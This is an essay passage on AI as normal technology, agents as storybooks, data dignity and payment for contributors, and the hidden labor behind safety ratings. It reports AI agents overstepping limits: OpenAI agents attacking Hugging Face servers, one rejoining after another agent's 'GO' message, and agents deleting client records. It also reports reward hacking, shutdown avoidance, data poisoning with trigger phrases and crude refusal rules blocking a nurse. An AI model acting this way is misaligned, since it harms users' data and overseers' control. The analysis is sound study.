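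Ted Underwood, who is sympathetic to this view, argues in *A more interesting upside of AI* that such checks need independent people. If someone automated the panels that award research grants, he says, the system would develop blind spots and need outside criticism. The critics could use AI, but somebody else would have to build or control it. He wants important tasks to involve debate among people who have separate legal standing and cannot edit or delete one another.

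Many of these institutions were created only after the damage was done. Congress created the SEC in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Society can tolerate this delay for biased grades, dull prose and even bank failures, because it can recover and write better rules. But rules written afterward would not help against a permanent loss of control, so how reassuring the analogy is depends on whether AI can do irreversible harm before anyone learns from smaller harms.

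### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, another Knight Institute essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also reject the picture of AI as a separate species, but for different reasons. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still have enormous effects. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

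Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about speed. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. The language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product that uses it. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and in the last stage, adaptation, people get extremely personalized software. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still uses some mid-20th-century technology because reorganizing it around something new is so hard.

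This argument doesn't depend on where a model's abilities come from. If a developer trained an equally capable system entirely on simulated puzzles, airlines and hospitals would still need years to reorganize around it. The cover-letter argument would fail for that system, because its output wouldn't derive from earlier applicants' letters. The policy recommendations also differ. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to many kinds of shock, and they warn that harsh measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Farrell finds their essay closer to his own view than the superintelligence forecasts, but he complains that it offers few specifics about which social changes to expect.

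The essay has drawn replies from people who expect superintelligence soon, including Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. A later LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, the argument about slow adoption could still be sound. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is a more useful critic because he sympathizes with the skeptics. He thinks their best arguments show, at most, that change will be slower and smaller than the superintelligence camp expects, not that AI is developing in a different direction.

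In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In July 2026, Narayanan added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. Four months later, Williams reported an assessment by the research organization METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. That is some evidence that the exception is starting to matter. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because faster progress in a laboratory doesn't make organizations such as hospitals change faster.

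### Agents as storybooks

Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the capacities of a human agent, and that people could reasonably debate how to handle such systems if they emerged. But they held that language models were no more agents than library card catalogs were, and predicted that making the models larger would not change this. Shalizi wrote more bluntly that the models lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. In his account, telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

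The obvious objection is that companies now sell systems that use tools and work for hours. Williams reports that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, concedes that this "agentic turn" makes a critic's job harder. He observes that companies have moved from selling systems that know things to selling systems that build things.

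Shalizi's remark about thermostats does not fit the storage system, though it may be true of a language model on its own. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. The storage system does the same with the bill and a target, but it can act in far more ways. Tools also weaken the argument about contact with the world, at least for software, because a system that runs a command can check whether it worked.

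*AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026), an essay first written for the *Economist*, responded to the new systems in October. It begins with Albert Lord's study of illiterate singers in 1930s Yugoslavia, who could perform epics of thousands of lines. The singers rebuilt each song from stock characters, formulas and situations instead of memorizing it, so no two performances were the same. Shalizi and Farrell argue that a language model has compressed nearly all written culture, including mathematics and programming, into patterns that work in a similar way.

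An agent is a model with added scaffolding, which Farrell (2026) calls a harness in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*. The model works the results of its commands into the story it is continuing. For instance, an agent looking for a proof writes an argument, runs it through a proof checker, and continues from the result.

Shalizi and Farrell use the same account to explain how agents go wrong. Because a model has learned all kinds of stories, it can slip from one role into another. They describe an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had apparently paused after realizing what it was taking part in. Another agent then sent a message saying "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and rejoined the attack.

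An analyst with the agent view could accept nearly all of this. A story-generating system that adjusts its actions based on their results comes close to meeting List and Pettit's definition of an agent. But the two views lead to different predictions. A system with a stable goal should look for another route when one is blocked, whereas a small cue might completely change what a system is trying to do if it is acting out a story. The Hugging Face agent fits the story account better, but it is only one case, and a system could behave in both ways at different times.

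James Evans, a co-author of the 2025 article, has taken a different path from Farrell and Shalizi. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept that people will share the world with billions of AI agents, and perhaps eventually trillions. They still see intelligence as collective, and conclude from this that supervising agents should rely on institutions with fixed roles. Training a model on human ratings, they argue, is like a parent correcting a child, and nobody can supervise billions of agents that way. A court works whoever the judge is, because the role has rules. Similarly, a labor department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

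This extends the 2025 article's remedies to systems that act, and it gives people concerned about agents something to build. But a court also depends on the judge staying in that role throughout the trial. If a two-letter message from another agent can change a system's role, an AI auditor needs protection from the systems it audits.

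## Data dignity and payment for the people behind the data

Farrell and colleagues expect AI to move power away from the people who supply its data, but they offer no plan for moving it back. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who now works at Microsoft, has been working on one for more than a decade. Under his proposal, which he calls *data dignity*, whoever runs an AI system would identify the people whose data mattered to an output, credit them and, if the output was valuable, pay them. He also thinks looking for those people would make AI safer, which could be true even if nobody were paid.

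### From unpaid posts to "There Is No A.I."

Lanier set out the idea in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) summarizes the book's argument that the internet's economics would make a few technology companies extraordinarily rich while leaving everyone else worse off. In one of Lanier's examples, a translation program learns from sentences that human translators have already matched across two languages, and it needs new ones as slang and the news change. The translators lose work to the program but aren't paid for the sentences.

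Five years later, Lanier and four co-authors restated this in economic terms. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies which treat data as free give people little reason to supply better data, distribute the gains unequally, and feed fears of automation. Treating data at least partly as labor could create a working market for it. But the main buyers are *monopsonists*, companies with so little competition that they can set the price, and they have done well paying nothing. In an article for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl added that paid data work might give people income and meaning if many traditional jobs disappeared.

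At that time the data were mostly social media posts, searches and ratings. Lanier applied the idea to large models in his April 2023 *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I." In a passage that Longreads reprinted, he calls the technology "an innovative form of social collaboration" and recommends thinking of it as a tool. He imagines a parent asking for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world with talking cats. A calculation might show that certain painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been essential to the result, and they would get credit and perhaps some money.

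Lanier has kept to this position in 2026. In an April lecture, reported in Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he compared crediting contributors to citation in science, which lets readers check where a claim came from. Boran recounts that on the podcast StarTalk he compared a language model to Wikipedia, though the model's contributors are less visible and contribute less voluntarily. On another podcast, Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, he presented paid creative work as an alternative to a universal basic income, which he considers unstable.

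### Opening the box and finding people

In the USC Annenberg essay *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier accepts that people could destroy themselves with AI. He also grants that describing AI as a new creature and describing it as a new form of collaboration are equivalent "from a strict technical point of view", so he recommends the collaboration description for what it lets people do.

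Tracing a model's outputs to the data behind them might help explain strange behavior. Nobody can read a model's weights, but people can read the human-made material it was trained on. Lanier told UnHerd in May 2023 that when a chatbot behaves weirdly, the explanation should be something like "it was parodying a soap opera or some fan fiction". In a talk at Berkeley that year, summarized in UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed calculating the relative influence of particular inputs on a result.

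For the bookkeeping firm's storage system, such a calculation might show that the decision to delete drew heavily on forum posts in which administrators advised clearing out old folders. The developer could then reduce the influence of those posts, or add others about checking for backups first. In the Annenberg essay, Lanier contrasts this with trying to persuade a creature not to hurt anyone, which reminds him of stories about genies who twist every wish. Carlsmith's boat-racing program is a modern version of the same story, so both men see the danger of giving instructions to a powerful system. Lanier thinks developers can avoid much of that danger by choosing what the system learns from.

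That depends on whether anyone can measure influence in a model trained on trillions of words. Even with a perfect measurement, searching for a forum post to blame would miss an important cause if the storage system learned to finish jobs quickly because quick work earned a higher reward. Many sources that can teach bad behavior are also useful. A model that had never read about a dishonest employee would be less likely to imitate one, but also worse at recognizing fraud in a client's accounts.

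Lanier also argues that treating AI as an alien entity makes it harder to regulate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Lanier didn't sign it, and told UnHerd that it "fundamentally still mystified the technology" by treating it as a new alien entity. He asked how regulators who think they are dealing with an alien can define harm or know which rules would help. If they see AI as people's work, they can at least ask who made it, who selected it and who sold the result.

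I think he is right that these questions are easier to act on, but the claim about harm goes too far.

A law can make owners pay for dog bites without relying on a theory of the dog's mind. Crane's customers at PocketOS lost access to their records whether or not the coding agent was a creature. The pause letter asked companies to stop a specific activity, and a company can stop training a model without deciding what a model is.

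Lanier compares AI to the Boeing 737 Max. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control module repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lanier told UnHerd that the module was probably useful in general. He blamed the crashes on how Boeing sold it, documented it, trained pilots for it, and withheld information from airlines that paid less. He expects the danger from AI to come from what surrounds the model, too. A company that tells customers to trust a chatbot as an intelligent companion makes an accident more likely.

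The history of the aircraft supports only part of this. Pilots did need better information and training, but the core technology was also part of the problem. The module relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had to rewrite the software to compare two sensors and to stop it from pushing the nose down repeatedly. Nobody at Boeing thought the module was alive, so the crashes are poor evidence that calling a machine a creature causes accidents. They are better evidence that a company can hide a dangerous machine behind reassuring paperwork, whether or not it calls the machine a creature.

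### How a mediator would bargain

Payment raises a practical problem because a single contributor has almost no bargaining power. Suppose a thousand system administrators have each written a good explanation of how to restore a deleted folder, and a developer needs only one. An administrator who asks for a dollar loses the sale to one who asks for fifty cents. Competition pushes the price down to nearly nothing, however much the explanation is worth to the developer.

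In September 2018, Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed an alternative to online services funded by targeted advertising in the Harvard Business Review article *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*. They thought it would need organizations called *mediators of individual data*. A mediator would negotiate royalties or wages for its members, much as a union does, and handle the contracts and accounts.

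If the thousand administrators joined one mediator, each would give it the exclusive right to license their new explanations. The mediator would offer the developer the whole collection at one price, perhaps with conditions about credit or use. The members would vote on the developer's counteroffer. The mediator would divide the money by a rule the members had agreed on, and those who disliked the result could take their future work to a rival mediator. Voting and leaving are also the members' main powers in Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an essay written as if such groups already existed and had millions of members.

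The mediator's power comes from being able to say no. That power weakens if the developer can find a good explanation outside the group, or if a member leaks one, which nobody can reliably prevent because anyone who can read an explanation can copy it. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, a report for the RadicalxChange Foundation, see this loss of power as a central problem for what they call data coalitions.

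Henderson and Prewitt also doubt that data can sensibly belong to one person. Someone who sends a DNA sample to the testing company 23andMe reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it. The same sample might help researchers diagnose a disease and help insurers discriminate against people prone to it. A price agreed between the customer and the company leaves out these other people. Henderson and Prewitt therefore want coalitions to make decisions democratically, owe legal duties to their members, and answer to one another for the effects of their decisions.

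This job is more demanding than selling explanations of folder recovery, and it needs legal support. The foundation outlined a law for it, the Data Freedom Act, in 2020. The European Union's Data Governance Act allows data intermediaries, but Henderson and Prewitt complain that it treats them as marketplaces, without the duties of a trustee. They reported in 2023 that coalitions had struggled to gain momentum without stronger government support.

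### What contributors have received so far

The largest copyright class settlement in US history has paid some contributors, but for a different reason from Lanier's. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment, but that downloading pirated copies was not. The class action that followed covered only the piracy.

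Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. It had reportedly downloaded about seven million copies, but only about 500,000 titles qualified after the parties removed duplicates and books that failed the legal tests. One test was timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which excluded some authors because their publishers had failed to register their books in time. The settlement pays about $3,000 per qualifying title before costs and fees, and for most trade books the default is an even split between author and publisher. Bloomsbury expected about $21 million for 14,087 titles, and many writers resented the publishers' half, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Strauss, 2026).

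A federal court gave final approval to Anthropic's copyright settlement on July 20, 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rightsholders began receiving first payments in the week of November 23. The payments cover nearly 450,000 works at $2,203.56 a title, about 70% of the award. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the remainder will follow after the company makes its final payment into the fund.

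The settlement pays an author the same amount whether the model learned a great deal from the book or almost nothing, and it pays no continuing royalty. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* notes that the deal creates no framework for future licensing. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book could train on them all without paying more. So the settlement gives developers a reason to avoid pirate libraries, but little reason to find out whose work matters to the model.

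Licensing deals do pay for continuing use, but the money often goes to an intermediary company. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. The users who wrote the discussions had no vote and no automatic share. Later that year, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title to license their books to an AI company for three years. This offer is closer to data dignity because each author could refuse it.

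Legislators could also make payment compulsory. In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Developers would owe royalties, based on revenue from their AI systems, to a central body that would distribute the money. This would spare each developer millions of separate negotiations and might pay writers whom no company would bother to contact. But creators would lose the power to withhold their work, which a mediator needs in order to bargain for them.

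### Strikes and planted signals

Contributors without a contract can try to pressure a company through the data it needs. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated *data strikes*, in which users of a recommendation system stop supplying ratings or delete old ones. They found that a strike could make recommendations noticeably worse and so strengthen an ordinary boycott. A later paper by Vincent and colleagues, *Data Leverage* (2021), adds the tactics of giving data to a competitor and deliberately supplying misleading data.

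A recommendation system needs current data on what its users like. A language model is harder to deprive of data, because its developer already has copies of old text and can generate more with earlier models. People on a data strike can withhold only what they write next, which matters most for current events and new software. They may not even control their old posts. In May 2024, some Stack Overflow users altered or deleted their answers to protest the site's agreement with OpenAI. The site restored answers and suspended some of the protesters.

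Changing data can take far fewer people than withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, studies a group whose members all alter their data in the same way. Suppose a job site trains a program on a million resumes to recognize applicants' skills. A thousand members put an unusual character in their resumes and arrange for each to carry the label "project manager". Ten other resumes happen to contain the character.

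The thousand members supply only 0.1% of the data, but they supply 1,000 of the 1,010 resumes that contain the character. In general, if the group supplies a share *a* of all the data, and a share *r* of everyone else's data happens to contain the signal, the group's share of the examples with the signal is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*).

Here that comes to about 99%, so a program that learns the usual label for each pattern will connect the character with project managers. A small group can succeed if its signal is rare enough. To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of resumes from a site for freelancers. The results closely matched their predictions, and very small groups could exert significant control.

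People with worse motives can use the same method. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A developer that guards against such sabotage will also make protest harder. It may be unable to tell from the data alone whether the documents came from freelancers seeking fairer treatment or from a criminal who wants a hidden way to control the model.

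### A dollar seventy each

Even contributors with bargaining power might have little to bargain for. *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the company split a tenth of that equally among a billion contributors, each would receive $1.70 for the quarter, or $6.80 a year at the same rate. Sending the money might cost more than that in some countries. The company also made an operating loss that quarter, so the $1.7 billion would have had to come from investors or higher prices.

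Lanier's reply is to start with far fewer people. In "There Is No A.I." he says that a payment system need not at first count the billions who have made what he calls ambient contributions, such as helping a model learn grammar. NAB Amplify, a trade publication that quotes the essay, also reports that he expects unions, guilds and similar groups to bring in more people over time. If a million people shared the same $1.7 billion, each would receive $1,700 a quarter. The Anthropic settlement is slightly smaller, but it also pays a limited group, and it comes to thousands of dollars a title because so few titles qualified.

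This makes the payments workable but somewhat weakens the principle behind them. Lanier argues for data dignity on the grounds that AI consists of everybody's work, yet under his starting plan nearly everybody would still go unpaid. The people most likely to qualify have a distinctive style or rare expertise, and many of them already earn something from it. A person whose ten thousand ordinary sentences helped a model learn how people apologize would have to wait for a guild before being paid.

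Another reply is that $1.70 reflects what one company earns now. Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, about a twelfth as much, and other developers would pay too. If AI companies earned a hundred times as much, a tenth of their revenue split equally would give each person $170 a quarter. That would matter a great deal to a poor family, though it wouldn't replace a lost salary. By then there might be little new human data left to bargain with, so contributors who want a share of that revenue would do better to win the right to it early.

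Some defenders care less about the size of the payment than about who has a say. Noema's *Governing Our Data* compares data coalitions to unions, which bargain over hours and working conditions as well as pay. A coalition might forgo payment in return for a promise not to use its members' medical records to set insurance prices. Dividing the money by a billion doesn't weaken this argument, but the argument makes payment a much smaller part of data dignity than the slogan "pay people for their data" suggests.

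### Whether payment would make AI safer

To pay contributors according to their influence, a developer would have to record where its data came from and estimate how much each source affected the model. Those records could help an engineer trace dangerous model behavior to its source. The developer could keep them without paying anyone, but payment would give contributors a reason to check the records and report mistakes, which could make them more accurate.

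Payment might also improve the data. A developer could pay administrators well for detailed accounts of deletions that went wrong, which they rarely publish for free, and a model trained on these accounts might learn to check for backups. Developers can already hire experts for this, so the gain would come mainly from people with useful experience whom recruiters wouldn't think to ask. But payment could also make the data worse. If income depended on measured influence, people would write whatever raised the measurement, just as websites fill pages with text written for search engines. Some would learn to plant signals, as Hardt's freelancers did, and the developer would be paying them to corrupt its model.

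Paying contributors would hardly change the danger that most worries Carlsmith. The storage system would have the same reason to remove a folder, and the same access to it, even if everyone who wrote its training data had been paid. A much more capable system with the goal of avoiding shutdown would be no easier to shut down. Lanier seems to see the need for something more direct, since the Foresight Institute podcast also covers a safety method that doesn't depend on paying contributors. It is inspired by multi-factor authentication, in which a person must prove their identity in more than one way before logging in.

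Bargaining could do more about this danger than payment. A large coalition of programmers might refuse to license new code to any developer whose agents could delete data without human approval. The threat might have some effect for software that changes quickly, at least until the developer found another supplier. But the coalition's members would have to want the condition enough to give up money for it. If their royalties were a share of AI revenue, as in India's proposal, people who now have no financial stake in the AI race would gain one, because they would earn more when companies sold more powerful agents and less when a government made those companies slow down.

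## What studies of hidden labor show about AI safety work

Lanier's proposals mostly concern people whose work developers used without hiring them. Developers also rely on data workers, usually paid through contractors, to judge which outputs are dangerous, offensive or helpful. Much of the research on these workers comes from *science and technology studies*, a field in which sociologists, anthropologists and historians examine how people make scientific facts and machines, often by watching them at work. When a company announces that its chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a researcher in this field asks who wrote the rule, who labeled the examples, how long they had for each one, and who settled disagreements.

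### Invisible work

The sociologists Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People notice work through signs such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the signs they look for depend on the situation. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, summarizes the three cases they discuss: people see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the work, or neither. In the first case, for example, a family enjoys a clean house and ignores the cleaner. In the second, a hospital patient sees nurses all day without noticing how much they coordinate.

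Like cleaners, data workers usually go unseen by the people who benefit from their work. When a model politely refuses a request, the user sees no sign of the person who once marked an answer to a similar request as dangerous.

Making work visible doesn't always help the worker. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that included Star and Strauss's article, points out that revealing work can have drawbacks. A record of how raters reached each decision would help an engineer find a confusing instruction, but it would also help a manager cut the time allowed for each item.

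### Suchman on the word "AI"

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thinks the term "AI" itself hides a lot. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing even while arguing fiercely about it. In a passage quoted by the education technologist Stephen Downes, she describes "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. She attributes its apparent solidity to "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists and officials who aren't sure what the word means assume that somebody else knows.

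The linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly objects to using the word "AI" for programs that play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces. She considers grouping them together part of the marketing. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) write in *Creating certainty where there is none* that influential technology commentators ascribe agency to AI in ways that obscure what people do.

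Suchman's criticism is useful after an accident. A bookkeeping firm that is told only "The AI deleted the folder" does not learn whose decisions to look into. But the complaint about lumping is somewhat weaker now that one model can translate, transcribe, write code and describe a photograph. Retraining that model may change all these abilities together, so there is often good reason to treat the model as one thing.

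### Latour's door-closer

The French sociologist Bruno Latour would include machines, as well as people, in an account of how work gets done. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour 1992) describes a door in Paris that visitors kept leaving open in winter. The managers could discipline every visitor, pay a porter, or install an automatic door-closer. Latour says we can find out what the closer does by imagining what people would have to do without it. People also have to adapt to the closer. If it has a strong spring, regular users learn to hurry through, while newcomers get bloody noses. Engineers have therefore delegated some labor and some rules of behavior to an object.

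A chatbot's refusal rule similarly takes over a job that a pharmacist might do in person, turning away a customer who asks how much of a drug would kill someone. A crude rule also blocks a nurse who needs the answer to treat an overdose, unless she has learned how to phrase the question.

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, Latour rejects both the slogan "Guns kill people", which makes the gun the cause, and the reply that people kill people, which makes it a neutral tool. An angry man who only wanted to injure somebody may want to kill once he has a gun, and that goal belonged to neither the man nor the gun beforehand. Latour concludes that action belongs to combinations of people and things. For example, he attributes flying to the US Air Force rather than to its B-52s.

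This is awkward for both views of AI. Defenders of the artifact view trace a system back to people, but people and a system together can cause outcomes that none of the people wanted. The bookkeeping firm wanted a smaller bill and the raters preferred finished jobs, but nobody wanted the client's records deleted. Defenders of the agent view say that the system deleted them, but it could only do that because the firm had given it access. Latour regards both the fully controllable tool and the technology that nobody can master as myths.

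However, his idea of action is broad enough to cover door-closers and speed bumps, which have no goals in List and Pettit's sense. It does little to distinguish them from the systems that worry Carlsmith, which might work around people's precautions. His advice to share responsibility among everyone and everything involved also doesn't help a court decide who should pay. The worker nearest the accident may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

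### Fieldwork among data workers

The best-known field study is the book *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. Over about five years, their team surveyed people who did small online tasks on four platforms and interviewed more than 200 in India and the United States. In one example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so the app's identity check can't match his selfie to the photo on file. Without the driver or his passenger knowing, the software sends both pictures to a woman in Hyderabad, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man.

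Gray and Suri also found that many workers helped one another find tasks and shared advice on how to do them, even though the platforms treated them as isolated individuals. This matters for safety ratings because raters who have discussed an instruction may not give independent opinions.

The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces for two to four months each. The Weizenbaum Institute's project page lists 15 participants from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany, in jobs including content moderation and labeling. One of them, the former moderator Botlhokwa Ranta, learned that former workers for the outsourcing company Sama, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs without pay. The project raised money, and Ranta helped eleven of the workers get home. Other participants reported that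 women were vulnerable to sexual abuse at work, according to Bot Populi's *The Data Workers' Inquiry*.

Workers may tell a colleague things they would not tell a visiting professor. But the project recruits people who already belong to unions, workers' councils or similar groups, so its findings can't show how common these experiences are. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its researchers surveyed Kenyan data workers through a messaging channel that a workers' collective had organized.

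Contracts provide evidence that doesn't depend on who agrees to talk. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) draws on employment contracts obtained through the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand the personal data that companies hold about them. The paper describes workplaces where data workers can lose pay or their jobs if they fail to meet time limits or accuracy targets. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) has five members of the African Content Moderators Union as co-authors, which gives workers some control over how researchers describe them.

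Some of this labor went directly into AI safety. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed by Sama, to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for a filter that would make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers earned less than $2 an hour, though OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which at the high end left about two minutes for each. Sama put the figure at 70, which would allow almost eight minutes.

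The material can cause lasting harm. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. He examined them for a lawsuit, so the number doesn't measure what share of all moderators become ill, but it does show that serious injury is not a rare accident in this work.

These problems are harder to correct because data workers commonly sign nondisclosure agreements, so a rater who thinks an instruction is dangerous may be unable to tell anyone outside the company. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* also reports that workers have no influence over the policies they apply, which keeps some of their knowledge out of the finished system.

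### Experts who write tasks and grading rules

As models improved, developers needed people who could judge harder work. Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers for AI developers. In October 2025, it said it was paying more than 30,000 experts a total of over $1.5 million a day. Their pay averaged more than $85 an hour, over forty times what Sama's workers earned on the ChatGPT filter.

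An expert may write a task and a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, instead of choosing between two answers. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice published in May 2025, OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and another AI model marked the answers. Developers can also use rubrics for reinforcement learning by turning the points into a reward.

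Suppose a cloud engineer writes a practice task for the storage system. Her rubric gives 10 points for cutting the bill by a third and 3 for listing every change, and subtracts 2 for each question to the customer. An AI that deletes the old folder at once and reports the deletion scores 13. A more careful one that asks whether a backup exists, gets no reply, leaves the folder alone and reports that it changed nothing scores 1. Training on these scores will make deleting without asking more common.

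The engineer herself might always check for a backup before deleting a folder, but do it so automatically that she didn't think to write it down. *A Web on the Wind* makes the general point that people aren't always aware of their own expertise or how it works. High pay wouldn't solve this, though a second engineer who watched her work might notice the missing criterion. The example also connects the two views, because the careless goal that an analyst with the agent view would find in the system began as an omission from somebody's list.

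### How disagreement disappears from a safety label

Developers often use a *harm classifier*, a program that learns from examples labeled by people to mark text as safe or unsafe. They can use it to block a chatbot's answers or to supply a reward in training. A classifier may apply a few hundred people's judgments to millions of conversations, so it matters how those people made their judgments.

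For *DICES Dataset*, the most detailed public study of such judgments, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 American raters to judge 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgments of every conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect. A judgment counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Raters called the conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were otherwise unsure.

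In-house safety experts had labeled the same conversations. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's in 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the other way around. So for about a third of these difficult conversations, a classifier would learn a different label depending on whom the developer asked. The experts had also helped write the rating guidelines, which makes them good judges of the company's policy but doesn't establish whether the policy is right.

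With a small panel, the label depends partly on luck. Suppose 40% of all raters would consider a reply unsafe. If a developer picks five at random, the chance that at least three of them call it unsafe is about 32%. Two developers with identical instructions could easily train their classifiers on opposite labels for the same reply. A panel of 104 would be more consistent, nearly always labeling the reply "safe", but the label still wouldn't show that two in five raters objected.

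It matters more if the objections come mostly from one group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Whose View of Safety?* using 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, most of which had divided earlier raters. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55.

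Those gaps are small on average, but the groups differ more on particular images. In simulated panels of five, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category that panels of everyone else passed. A developer who relied on majority vote in a mixed crowd could miss those images. But demographic categories are only a rough guide. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than their demographic group does.

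In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the DICES raters disagreed. For each rater, they trained a small set of if-then rules to reproduce that person's labels, then compared these with rules that reproduced the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Clearer instructions might prevent this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Their reading was reasonable, because the written policy didn't specify whether this was acceptable.

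Other disagreements reflected different standards. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded with kind words about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better training for raters wouldn't settle this disagreement, because someone would still have to decide how firmly a chatbot should correct a false belief. A majority vote treats a misread instruction, a gap in the policy and a difference in values as the same kind of error.

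Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a classifier would flag whatever any group found harmful. This would protect people who are outvoted. But the added rules can only make a classifier stricter, so the nurse who asks about overdoses would probably get more refusals.

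Instructions and question wording can also change raters' judgments. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports that prompting raters to think about their own experiences reliably shifted their judgments of harm. The paper warns that a company could use such prompts to get the labels it wants, though in this study they widened the range of answers. Rastogi and colleagues found that people gave lower scores when asked how harmful an image was to them than when asked how harmful others would find it.

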